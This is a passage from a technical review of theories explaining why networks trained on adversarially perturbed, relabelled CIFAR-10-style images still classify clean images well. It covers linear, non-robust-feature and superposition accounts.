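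The models also predict that larger perturbations will raise accuracy, or at least not lower it, because the perturbation term grows in proportion to the budget. The linear formula therefore can't explain why Park and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy when they halved the budget.

Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations are an even clearer exception. The orthogonal model cannot account for them, because training there reaches the same boundary from any random start, so two networks trained on the same images have no separate quirks. The wide-network model allows for quirks through the remainder $\xi_n$, but its theorem applies only when they are small. The theorem does not cover an attack designed to suppress the shared part of the perturbation.

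The ResNet's perturbations worked with a budget of 0.5 because it relies on much finer patterns than the average appearance of a class. A rough calculation suggests that 0.5 would be too small for a classifier that just adds up the labelled training images, whether or not they are orthogonal. For two classes of equal size, flipped labels work on such a classifier if the budget exceeds half the distance between the two average images. If the averages of two CIFAR-10 classes differ by five brightness levels per pixel value, they are about 1.1 apart, so the budget would have to exceed about 0.55. Many classes probably differ by more than five levels, since planes usually have bright sky behind them and frogs do not.

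Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only low-level features, meaning the training images themselves, while a deep network also builds more abstract features that an attack may exploit.

The theorems show that the new network copies the source classifier's answers, but not whether those answers are correct. In the test with 10,000 noise images, the source classifier had learned random labels for random images, so the 99% measured only how well the new network recovered memorised labels, much as in Wallace's example with 32 points. Accuracy on new photographs also depends on the source classifier generalising well, which neither proof addresses. Kumano and colleagues state that they do not consider whether the features in the perturbations are robust.

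### Theories in which networks choose their features

Other theories describe how a network's hidden units come to respond to particular features during training. They were written to explain adversarial examples in general, but we can ask what they imply for relabelled images.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, study images that each combine a few features out of many. They prove that, in standard training, hidden units pick up small amounts of many features besides the ones they mainly respond to. These dense mixtures have little effect on natural images, which contain only a few features each, but an attacker can perturb an image along the whole mixture at once. Adversarial training removes much of the mixture. If the mixtures favour features of the right class, a perturbation in the relabelling experiment adds a little of many genuine class features, and a new network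 can learn from it. If the mixtures were arbitrary, the network would learn nothing useful for clean images.

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) model images as having robust features, which are strong but appear in few places, and non-robust features, which are weak but appear in many. They prove that a network with standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, and that successful perturbations act on those.

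The non-robust features explanation comes closest to predicting the deterministic result. The perturbation adds the target class's non-robust features to the image and leaves the original class's robust features in place. A new network with the same bias toward non-robust features would learn those and mostly ignore the robust ones, so it would classify clean images correctly. This would also explain why the CIFAR-10 network predicted the true class more often than the shifted one.

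The weakness of this explanation is that the preference follows from how the model distributes the features over the image, and it is hard to check whether photographs distribute them the same way. The prediction also requires the preference to persist in the relabelled set, where the balance between the two kinds of feature differs from that in natural images.

### Does superposition predict the result?

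In superposition, a layer fits in more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$, of length 1, and strength $a_i$, then reading off feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, (v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active in any natural image, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading for "cat".

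Stevinson and colleagues tested this in an artificial task where a network has to squeeze the evidence for many classes through a few dimensions. To turn class $s$ into class $t$, the best perturbation changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

$$w_i \cdot (w_t - w_s),$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that the network uses for class $i$. Perturbations found by PGD matched this prediction closely. Their cosine similarity with it, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks arranged their features more alike. That fits the finding that perturbations which transfer well are also good for training.

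But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a formula for the attack alone does not show that superposition causes the weakness. The formula above gives the best attack on any linear network of this kind, including one with enough room for every class.

The same formula also shows what a new network could learn. Suppose the targets are random, and the class directions have equal length and are evenly spread, so that they sum to zero. The average perturbation with target $t$, taken over the original classes, then changes the evidence for class $i$ in proportion to $w_i \cdot w_t$, which is largest when $i = t$. A new classifier that compares an input with the average training input for each label would therefore recognise clean inputs correctly.

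In this simple setting, the new classifier succeeds because the perturbations contain direct evidence for the target class, not because of superposition. Superposition helps to explain why small perturbations fool a network, but it makes the training signal less clean. With seven classes spaced evenly around a circle, the perturbation also raises the evidence for the two neighbouring classes, by 62% as much as for the target. If each class had its own dimension, this spillover would vanish.

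Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network could also learn from the interfering features themselves. Whether it could depends on why the features overlap. If "cat" overlaps with "whiskers" because the two occur together in photographs, a new network trained on perturbations that raise "whiskers" learns a real association. It learns a false one if "cat" overlaps with "wheel" only because the layer has too few dimensions to keep all its features separate. Stevinson and colleagues give some reason to expect the helpful kind of overlap, since they find that correlations in the data influence how a network arranges its features.

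The evidence from realistic networks is indirect, because Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network and observe the effect. Instead, they examined ResNet-18s with different degrees of adversarial training, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more robust ResNets more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpreted as a sign of less superposition. This is consistent with the failure of relabelled images made from an adversarially trained source classifier, but so is every other explanation in which adversarial training removes fragile features.

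Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers, including some for CIFAR-10, and varied its width to make the class directions overlap more or less. Using such networks as source classifiers and training new ones on the relabelled images would give an approximate test. If superposition supplies the useful signal, the new networks' clean accuracy should change with the width of that layer, even among source classifiers that are equally accurate and equally easy to fool.
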